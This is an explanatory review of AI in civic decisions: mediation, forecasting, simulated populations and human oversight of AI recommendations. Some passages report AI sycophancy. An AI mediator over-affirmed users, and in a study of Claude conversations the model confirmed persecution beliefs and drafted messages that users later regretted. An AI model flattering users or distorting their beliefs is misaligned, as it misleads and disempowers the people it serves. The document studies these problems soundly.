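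The sellers became slightly less negative after messages from the AI mediator, but not after those from the human mediators. Another language model scored the sellers' emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with people's judgements for anger but not at all for fear.

The experiment made mediation easier than usual. The AI and human mediators could both see how many points each side had given to each issue, whereas a real mediator has to find this out from people who may be hiding it. The human mediators were also novices with half a page of instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how AI compares with professional mediators.

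Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared how well an AI and professional mediators could discover what people wanted. In their first study, 38 students prepared to negotiate with imaginary flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for about ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

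The AI also agreed with people too readily. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages, and users complained that it was "too positive". On a five-point scale, students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues an average of 0.20 points more important afterwards, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important.

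A change like this can make a bargain harder to find. If a flattering mediator persuaded the shopkeepers that the evening was worth 8 to them, and the residents that the morning was worth 8 to them, splitting both periods would seem to give each side 9. Trading would still give each side 10, but its advantage over splitting would shrink from 3.5 to 1.

After Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask how the flatmates might see things, its rate of affirmation fell to 17%, so the problem seems at least partly fixable. But these results concern how people felt before a negotiation, so they do not show that anyone would have reached a better agreement.

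### Accepting a decision without agreeing with it

People can accept a statement or a bargain without agreeing with it. They may be tired of arguing or think they could not get anything better. The better a tool is at producing acceptance, the easier it is for the people in charge to present reluctant acceptance as support.

One reply is that democracies depend on people accepting decisions they disagree with. Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people who did not get their way to treat the decision as legitimate. A bargain also needs only acceptance, since the residents can honour the deal over the kerb without approving of delivery vans. But a council needs stronger evidence to claim that the town agrees with a proposal than to claim that the town accepts it.

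In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people on the losing side accept a decision. They asked 181 people to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants then explored a map of other people's predicted positions. They could select a person on the map, read about that person's life and listen to extracts from a recorded interview. For each proposal, everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote.

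The map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 76th percentile of those who had not seen it. Participants' understanding of how the decision was made rose by a similar amount, but their support for the policies did not measurably change. They trusted the decision more while still disagreeing with it, so the rise in trust was a poor guide to whether they had changed their minds.

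The researchers had also used an AI to interview about half of the participants in advance, for around 45 minutes each. These people felt more heard, but the map raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they may have felt more invested in the process and so were more resentful when they lost. If so, a council that asks residents for long, personal contributions and then decides against them may get less credit for listening than it expects.

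The effects on relations between participants were mixed. People who saw the map viewed others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but they did not become consistently more curious about them or more willing to engage with them. Hearing from opponents sometimes made the divisions more obvious, and one participant feared that a conversation with people of opposing views would not end well for anybody. Respect may be enough for someone to accept the result of a single vote, but neighbours who share a kerb will have to negotiate again when a shop changes hands or a new block of flats opens, so they also need to be willing to talk.

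A council could ask residents separately whether they agree with a proposal and whether they could live with it, then publish both figures. If 85% could live with Saturday closing but only 40% agreed with it, the council would have grounds to try it but not to say that the town wanted it.

High trust in a process does not show that the process deserves it. To study how people respond to losing, Fulay and colleagues had fixed every result in advance and chosen which real people appeared on the map so that the crowd seemed to oppose each participant. Some participants correctly suspected that the percentages were made up. One was reassured by hearing a recording of their own interview, which seemed to prove that the people on the map were genuine.

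## Foreseeing consequences

A council that knows 85% of the town could live with closing the High Street on Saturdays still doesn't know what the closure would do. Drivers might switch to the road past the primary school, or shoppers might go to the retail park and keep going there on weekdays. Officials could use AI to look up what happened in other towns, list possible effects, estimate the probability of a particular effect, or try the plan on simulated residents. Researchers have tested all four methods, but only the probability estimates have been checked many times against later events.

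### Looking up harms that others have reported

Many consequences that would surprise a decision-maker have already happened to someone else. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of the same name that collects such cases for computer scientists. The program takes articles from technology outlets such as WIRED and MIT Technology Review. A language model screens them by title and then by content, summarises each harm, and files it under the part of life it affects, such as health or politics. At the time of the study, the catalogue held about 5,700 summaries. Each summary links to the original article so that users can check it.

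Nine researchers first listed the harmful effects of technology in their own field, from memory and an online search. With BLIP, they added seven more on average. In a second study, six researchers looked for consequences that might apply to their current projects. All six found several, in under 15 minutes on average, and could act on some immediately.

These studies were small. The first counted how many consequences people could list, and almost anyone will list more after reading a catalogue of harms. The second is more persuasive because the researchers had to judge whether each harm was relevant to work they knew well, though nobody followed the projects to see which harms occurred.

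Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, explain that examples might work better than the usual aids because they supply some of the knowledge a developer lacks. Designers already had decks of cards with questions such as what difficulties a system would meet in other countries, but a developer who knows nothing about other countries can't answer that question. None of the 20 researchers in an earlier interview study routinely used such tools.

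A catalogue of news stories can reveal only what a reporter noticed. The council could learn that another town's closure sent traffic past a school if parents there had complained to the local paper. But it might find no story about a closure that cost forty shops 2% of their trade each. Retrieval therefore works best for consequences that the actor can't see but somebody else can, and does little for those spread too thinly for anyone to notice.

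### Asking a model what could go wrong

A language model can also suggest effects that nobody has reported for a given plan. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, trained models to do this for new AI products. They started with 17,590 news articles that mentioned harms from AI. GPT-3.5 extracted the harms from each article and separately described the technology without mentioning anything negative, which produced 37,689 pairs of a description and a harm. After further training on most of these pairs, Mistral-7B, a small open model, could write a harm for an unfamiliar technology from its description.

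The trained model's suggestions scored about as well as those of GPT-4, a much larger model, for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. They also covered some categories of harm that GPT-4 missed. An evaluator can judge whether a harm is plausible but not whether it will happen. Harms that resemble familiar news stories will also tend to seem plausible, which gives a model trained on news stories an advantage.

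The training data also limits what such a model suggests. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024), the fuller account of the study, reports that 64% of the news articles came from the United States and India. Scholars had written about AI causing alienation and loss of agency, but these harms did not appear in the news data, so the trained models did not suggest them.

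Models without this extra training have biases of their own. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked GPT-4 for ten stories about harm to people's well-being. Nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. They got better coverage by giving it a list of 50 specific harms that people had already drawn up. A council would probably also get better coverage by asking about deliveries, buses, noise and disabled access in turn than by asking what could go wrong.

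### Stories about a law

Barnett and her co-authors used the stories to study Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about some uses of AI, including the labelling of certain AI-generated content. For each harm on the list, GPT-4 wrote three short stories, set in the United States in 2029, in which AI-generated news caused that harm. The researchers then gave it the text of Article 50, and it rewrote each story as if the law were in force. After two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harms, 117 pairs covering 39 harms remained. Then 234 people rated them from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the risk to vulnerable groups.

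The original stories averaged 3.66 for severity, and the rewritten versions scored 0.38 lower. The drop was larger for harms to work (0.63) and politics (0.56), while harms to security and social cohesion did not change significantly. Raters found the stories quite plausible (3.94), and the law hardly changed that rating.

In one of the stories, a reader called Mary is trapped in a partisan echo chamber. In the version rewritten with the law in place, labels saying "AI-generated" lead her to question what she reads and look for human-written articles with opposing arguments. The severity rating fell by two points. But the improvement depends on Mary noticing the label and acting on it, which she does because GPT-4 wrote the story that way. If she had ignored the label, as a real reader might, the same law would have made little difference to the rating.

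Barnett and colleagues are careful to call these *perceived* effects, and they offer the method as a first step before experiments or pilot schemes. Used this way, the story about Mary helps by exposing a testable assumption, that readers change what they read when they see a label, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

A follow-up, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues' *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), adds public evaluations of policies and expert estimates of their cost. It also uses a language model to estimate how much people would think each policy reduces harm. This makes it practical to compare many policies, but the model could be wrong about people's perceptions, which could themselves differ from a policy's actual effect.

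### Forecasts that can be scored

No later event could show that a plausibility rating of 3.94 was wrong. A probability is easier to check, as long as the question has a date and a clear test. For example, the council might ask whether more than 400 cars will pass the school between noon and one o'clock on the first Saturday in June.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

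Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of more than 400 cars scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if she is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if she is wrong. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The formula gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is 80%, she expects an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen it to 0.20. A single result is still weak evidence of her skill, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five, so testers average the score over many questions.

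ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with expert human forecasters, now reports scores on a scale called the Brier Index. Always guessing 50% scores 50% on this scale, and perfect forecasts score 100%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The change makes scores easier to read but doesn't affect the ranking.

### AI and the best human forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the cup's human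 entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems, or bots. It chose the bots by their results on separate questions, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions would not affect which bots were on the team. It also hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

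| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, though this doesn't prove that they are equal. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the data were compatible with a range from about a 5-point lead for the professionals to about a 2-point lead for the bots.

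The near-tie also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

Evidence from ForecastBench supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute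 acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

Another objection concerns the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasters receive the market's current price, which is itself a good forecast. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous post with instructions for reproducing its figures, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the site's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters and the AI systems, had reliably beaten that price by August. Similar scores on these questions may partly show that both groups stayed close to the market price.

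Some earlier claims that AI had caught up deserve less weight because the models were tested on events that had already happened. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these results as unreliable because information about the outcome can leak into the test. For example, a model's training data may include the result of an election, or a search tool may return an article written after the vote.

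The live contests are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At that price, the council could get forecasts for the school road, the bus times and the takings of every shop.

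Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, credits the success of AI forecasting systems mainly to the amount of research they can do. One system read Amharic election results, which Ethiopia's electoral board had published as PDFs, to answer a single question. The writer adds that the systems are sometimes overconfident, and that working out how to use accurate forecasts in decisions may be the harder problem.

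### When an accurate forecast gives bad advice

A council deciding on a policy needs to know what difference the policy would make. A *conditional forecast*, the probability of an outcome given that somebody takes an action, can be a poor guide to that difference, because whatever leads people to act may also influence the outcome.

Imagine a policing policy that towns can adopt for a year at a time. Times are bad in 40% of years. Towns adopt the policy in 80% of bad years but only 10% of calm ones. In bad years it cuts the risk that crime will rise from 70% to 50%, and in calm years from 20% to 10%. Over 1,000 years of town records, the results would look like this:

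| | Years with the policy | Crime rose | Years without it | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad times | 320 | 160 (50%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Calm times | 60 | 6 (10%) | 540 | 108 (20%) |
| All years | 380 | 166 (44%) | 620 | 164 (26%) |

The policy reduces the risk of rising crime in both good and bad years. But an accurate forecaster who didn't know which kind of year it was would give a 44% chance of rising crime if a town adopts the policy and 26% if it doesn't. A mayor would conclude from these numbers that the policy makes crime worse. The numbers in the bottom row are misleading because 84% of the years with the policy were bad ones, compared with 13% of the years without it.

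To find the effect, the forecaster has to apply each choice to the same mixture of years. If every town always had the policy, crime would rise in 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% of years. If no town ever had it, crime would rise in 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. (The first figure matches the 26% in the table only by coincidence.)

Scoring the forecasts would not expose the mistake. In the years when towns adopt the policy, a forecaster who says 44% can expect an average Brier score of about 0.25, which is better than the 0.28 expected for one who says 26%, the right answer to the mayor's question. The forecaster with the better record would therefore persuade the mayor to scrap a policy that works.

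One remedy is to make separate forecasts for bad and calm years, then combine them as above. Real decisions involve many such circumstances, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team. An AI could work through them at modest cost. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method will fail if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

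A town could also decide by tossing a coin. Half of the bad years and half of the calm ones would then have the policy. Crime would rise in 26% of the years with the policy and 40% of the years without it, so the conditional forecast would match the policy's effect. Few mayors would decide crime policy this way, but a council might use a coin toss to choose which streets to close first.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts, because a player can load a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Real towns are harder to predict than Freeciv, but the tests may show how much less accurate a system is at predicting what an action would cause than at predicting what will happen.

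There is reason to expect AI systems to be less accurate on conditional questions. About a year before the *Astral Codex Ten* article, the institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems had improved since then but still trailed top superforecasters. The near-tie in the Metaculus contests therefore may not hold for the questions a council would most like to ask.

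### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also affect events once people hear them, as Merton noted in his 1936 article on unanticipated consequences. Researchers now call this *performative prediction*, and it can make a useful forecaster look worse than a harmful one.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a city's hospital has an 80% chance of running out of beds in January. In response, the city postpones routine operations and opens another ward, and the hospital does not run out. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored, even though the warning may have been correct when the forecaster gave it and may have saved lives.

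The forecaster could improve her record by giving a weaker warning. Suppose the city responds in proportion to the announced danger, so that after a public forecast of *p* the chance of a shortage is 0.8 − 0.7*p*. Announcing 80% lowers the chance to 24%. Only a forecast of about 47% matches the resulting chance, because 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.47 ≈ 0.47.

| Forecast announced | Chance of a shortage afterwards | Expected Brier score |
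|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 0.50 |
| 47% | 47% | 0.25 |

The second forecast halves the forecaster's expected score and leaves the city with nearly twice the risk. Developers who judged an AI system only by its score on public warnings would reward the wrong forecast.

A bank run shows the opposite problem. Suppose a sound bank has a 2% chance of failing this month, but a widely trusted AI puts it at 90%. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The forecast's score of 0.01 is close to perfect, so anyone looking at the record would credit the AI with foresight, even though its mistake caused the failure.

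In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns that a prediction can help bring about its own outcome through decision-makers, markets and public opinion. She recommends that policymakers explore several possible futures instead of relying on one prediction. This should reduce the pressure towards any single outcome, but a set of possible futures can't be scored the way a probability can.

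The hospital forecaster could instead say that there is an 80% chance of a shortage *if the city does nothing*. This is clearer for the city, but once the city acts, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. She could also seal her forecast in an envelope and open it in February, but then her record would be sound and the city would have had no warning.

### Running artificial people through a policy

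A simulation avoids one of these difficulties because a researcher can run the same artificial town with and without a policy and compare the results. Older simulations gave each artificial person a few fixed rules. In newer ones, a language model plays each person from a description that includes details such as age, job and income. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists examples, including simulations of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 artificial people and of campaigns to reduce vaccine hesitancy. It notes that even artificial people based on census data sometimes behaved in ways that did not fit their descriptions.

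*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers that uses artificial people mainly to debate proposals. For the High Street, a language model might propose a shopkeeper, a bus driver and a wheelchair user, each with a set of values. The characters make proposals and object to one another's. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats an unanswered objection as conceded. Proposals that withstand the objections go into reports, which assess them by different standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the characters still disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement rather than forcing a consensus.

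A council could learn from this that the plan would leave a wheelchair user nowhere to be dropped off, but not how many people would visit the shops. KITA AI can optionally connect to a separate simulation for questions like that, though the simulation would have to suit the subject. The result also depends on the cast, because no later step will add the wheelchair user if nobody includes her at the start.

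KITA AI can rerun past policy debates using only web pages from before the debate ended, to see whether it arrives at the same outcome. Since the language model's training data may include that outcome, a second test changes the original situation and checks whether the proposals change accordingly. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no accuracy figures from either test. They say the system's output carries the biases of the underlying models and that nobody should treat it as a public consultation.

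*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives figures for a different system, comparing its simulated results with real opinion surveys. The measure is *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated results to match the real ones. The table covers questions the system had not seen, from survey families it had seen.

| Method | Share of answers that would have to change |
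|---|---|
| Simulated population | 4.5% |
| Statistical model based on demographics | 5.1% |
| National figure | 5.6% |

The simulation was the most accurate, but it beat using the national figure by only about one answer in 100. Most of what looks like knowledge of a particular group could therefore be knowledge of the country as a whole. Its advantage was clearer in predicting which way groups differed, where it was right 84% of the time compared with 77% for the statistical model. General-purpose Claude models came close to the simulation on that test and beat it on a set of new questions.

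Results from South Korea were less encouraging. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that artificial citizens did not reliably reproduce how opinions varied across real demographic groups. It also compared simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. The artificial citizens made varied, reasoned arguments and answered each other's points. The study concludes that finding arguments and representing a population are different uses and should be tested separately. A council could use artificial residents to discover an objection it had missed, then survey real residents to find out how many share it.

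To show that artificial people respond to a policy change as real people do, researchers need to compare them with the results of an experiment in which some people face the change and others don't. Even a perfect match with an opinion survey would not show this. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* cites research in which prompted language models exaggerated the effects of such changes.

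Exaggerated effects matter less when a council is ranking options than when it is deciding whether one is worth its cost. Suppose free tickets would raise Saturday bus use by 4 percentage points and posters would raise it by 1, but a simulation triples both effects. It would still correctly rank the tickets above the posters. But if the tickets are worth their cost only when they add at least 10 points, the council would fund them because the simulation predicted 12, and it would lose money.

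Some developers try to correct the output. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) applies artificial populations to the COVID-19 response and includes a "calibration layer", a learned formula that transforms the probabilities the artificial people produce. Such a correction is most trustworthy for policies like those it was fitted to. A correction learned from mask rules might not hold for a curfew, because people could have different reasons for obeying.

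*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (2025) recommends starting with situations where somebody can check the answer. Before simulating the effects of closing the High Street, for instance, the council could simulate last year's street festival and compare the result with the traffic counts. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, want firm limits on when governments may use such simulations, because the results are hard to validate. They add that accurate models of behaviour can also be used harmfully. A simulation that shows why residents would reject a plan could also show which message would wear down their resistance.

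### Effects that have no precedent

These methods suit problems like the road past the school, because many towns have closed streets and the cars are easy to count. The consequences of changing the gases in refrigerators were harder to foresee. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and poisoned people. Around 1930, manufacturers began to replace them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which neither burned nor poisoned anyone in ordinary use. A catalogue of reported harms would have made a strong case for the change by listing the poisonings, but it could not have included damage to the ozone layer, because no product was then known to have caused any.

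Forecasters would have done no better. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust for what is special about the case, so they have no starting point when nothing similar has happened. They also need someone to ask the question, and in 1930 nobody had a reason to ask about ozone. Any forecast would have taken decades to score, and a good record on questions about the next four months is weak evidence of skill over fifty years.

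AI progress may be a current example. *Astral Codex Ten* reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. *Astral Codex Ten* counts this forecast among their failures. Some experts see no flaw in the forecasters' method, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, and mistakes about different AI abilities may all be the same mistake repeated. Others suspect that past rates of progress are a poor guide in this field. A few years of closely connected outcomes are too little evidence to show which view is right.

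A simulation of 1930 would have included ozone chemistry only if a programmer had thought to put it in. A language model asked to list possible harms might have mentioned the upper atmosphere, but probably among hundreds of other suggestions, and people rating their plausibility would have had little reason to pick it out.

An explanation of how CFCs would destroy ozone eventually revealed the danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Other scientists could test the reactions in a laboratory and look for the chlorine in the air, without waiting for the damage. In 1985, British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring.

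## Helping people judge and judging for them

To decide whether the council should close the High Street, somebody has to judge whether a quieter town centre is worth more cars outside the primary school. Even a perfect forecast of Saturday traffic would not settle that. An AI can contribute to the decision in five ways, listed in order of how much of the work it takes over.

| Role of the AI | Example | What the councillor still does |
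|---|---|---|
| Showing evidence | Traffic counts from six towns that closed a street | Works out what the counts mean for her town |
| Asking questions | "Who would lose most if shoppers went elsewhere?" | Answers from her own knowledge and values |
| Offering options | Every Saturday, one Saturday a month, or mornings only | Compares them, and may think of another |
| Recommending | "Close it one Saturday a month" | Accepts or rejects the advice |
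| Deciding | The program orders the barriers | Reverses the order, if she can |

When the AI shows evidence, the councillor weighs it herself, but the AI has already picked six towns out of many. Questions add no facts, but they direct her attention. A question about shoppers makes her think of the shops, and she may forget about people with asthma. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) points out that an AI built for factual precision may leave citizens little room to reflect, while one built to prompt reflection may bring in its own framing. A list of options narrows her thinking further than a question does, because she is unlikely to choose something that isn't on it.

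To recommend one Saturday a month over every Saturday, the program has to treat some amount of lost trade as equal to some amount of clean air. The traffic counts don't provide that weighting. If the councillor doesn't supply it, it comes from the program's makers or from the text they trained it on.

The table is not ordered by influence. A one-sided selection of evidence could sway the councillor more than an open recommendation, because she can at least argue with the recommendation.

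### When a person always follows the advice

Suppose an official decides 1,000 market stall applications a year. An AI recommends yes or no on each, and she has followed every recommendation. Formally, she made all the decisions, but her record would look the same whether she read each application and agreed with the AI or signed without reading.

The difference is what she would have done with bad advice. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, she received 50 bad ones. An official who caught just one bad recommendation in ten would have only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of overruling none all year. The fact that she overruled none is then strong evidence that she was hardly checking. But if the AI made only one mistake all year, an official who catches half of all mistakes would still have a 50% chance of overruling none.

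Her managers could find out more by planting some wrong recommendations and correcting any she approved before they took effect. If she approved those too, the AI would be making the decisions, even if she were officially responsible for them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI in research, warns against keeping a human only "ceremonially" in the loop.

Nobody can plant a wrong answer about the High Street in this way, because the right answer depends partly on what the councillor values. She could instead write down her own view and her reasons before opening the recommendation, so that she would know if she then changed her mind.

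### Whether the person improves the decision

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice because they do not understand it. Their vigilance can fade after a run of accurate answers, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, so they may check a more reliable AI less carefully.

Both mistakes affect whether the official is useful. Suppose she now catches half of the bad recommendations but also overrules 10% of the good ones.

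| AI's error rate | Mistakes in 1,000 if the AI decides | Mistakes in 1,000 if the official has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 200 missed + 60 added = 260 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 missed + 95 added = 120 |

She is equally careful in both rows, but she improves the weak system's results and worsens the strong one's. With these habits, she helps only if the AI is wrong in more than one in six cases.

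*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 experimental results. A gain of that size would move an average person to about the 70th percentile of those working without AI. Only 171 of the results also compared people using AI with the AI working alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

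The same team's 2024 review, by Vaccaro and colleagues, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, people and AI working together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while working together on creating content produced gains.

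Results varied greatly between studies, so the averages don't reliably predict what will happen in any particular office. But the averages do undermine the assumption that giving a human the final decision always makes it safer. As AI improves, it will outperform the person on more tasks, and a casual human check will more often do harm.

This argument applies to tasks where researchers can score answers against a known right answer. Deciding stall applications might be such a task if the rules for granting them are clear, but nobody has a known right answer for how much a town should value clean air.

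### What a person can lose

For questions of value, researchers need another way to describe what can go wrong when people rely on AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say that a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are inauthentic to their values;
- their actions are misaligned with their values.

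In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or she might know what the forest is like and care about it, but be pressured in the conversation to put economic needs first. Or she might keep her own view, ask an AI to write her public comment, and submit one that does not express that view.

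The definition concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, so losing a skill does not count in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off in this sense. The same is true of someone who accurately understands a proposal, votes according to her values and loses. Deferring to someone is not necessarily a loss either. Patients who follow their doctors' advice give doctors the power to mislead them, but a patient is no worse off if her doctor serves her interests well.

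By this standard, the official who signs everything is not disempowered as long as the advice is accurate and fits her values. That may be right for her. But the applicants may have expected a person to consider their cases, and the definition leaves out their loss because it considers only the individual user.

Inauthentic value judgements are the hardest of the three to identify, because a good conversation can also change what somebody thinks about a forest. Sharma and colleagues define values as deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, so a new judgement is authentic if it fits those principles. Later regret is one of the few signs in a transcript that a judgement was inauthentic, but people can regret a sound judgement or feel content with one that resulted from manipulation.

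### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's Clio tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A more capable model then rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from "none" to "severe". The study measures the potential for harm more than actual harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what the user really values or did next.

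Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agents were persecuting them, or called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs, and more often confirmed them when users asked it to.

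The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no clear cases of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

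Small rating errors could greatly distort percentages this low. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. If the model wrongly marked 1 in 2,500 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

The researchers also looked at over 500,000 conversations users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, which people can hardly complain about while they still hold it. Approval fell well below average when users had judged or acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

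This is a problem for developers who train AI on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a program like those developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. Selecting answers by its scores did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so they don't prove that people prefer to give up their judgement.

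### Seven minutes of questions

An AI that only asks questions gives users no verdicts to adopt. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such questions would improve a later discussion between people in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Their 1,173 American participants, in 391 groups of three, each read a neutral summary of one policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

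For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to an AI instructed to stay neutral. It asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group of three then discussed the policy by text.

The researchers scored the discussions on a standard index that rewards giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written alone. Of the AI groups, 61.8% scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the AI had made no difference.

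Writing alone did not measurably improve the discussions, and left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. One explanation is that people who think alone mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe. The AI's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

The same language model asked the questions and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards a style that its questions encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, with reassuring results, but having people score all the discussions would be more convincing. They also stress that ordinary chatbots, which people use to get answers, might not have the same effect.

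### Tools that question voters or train them

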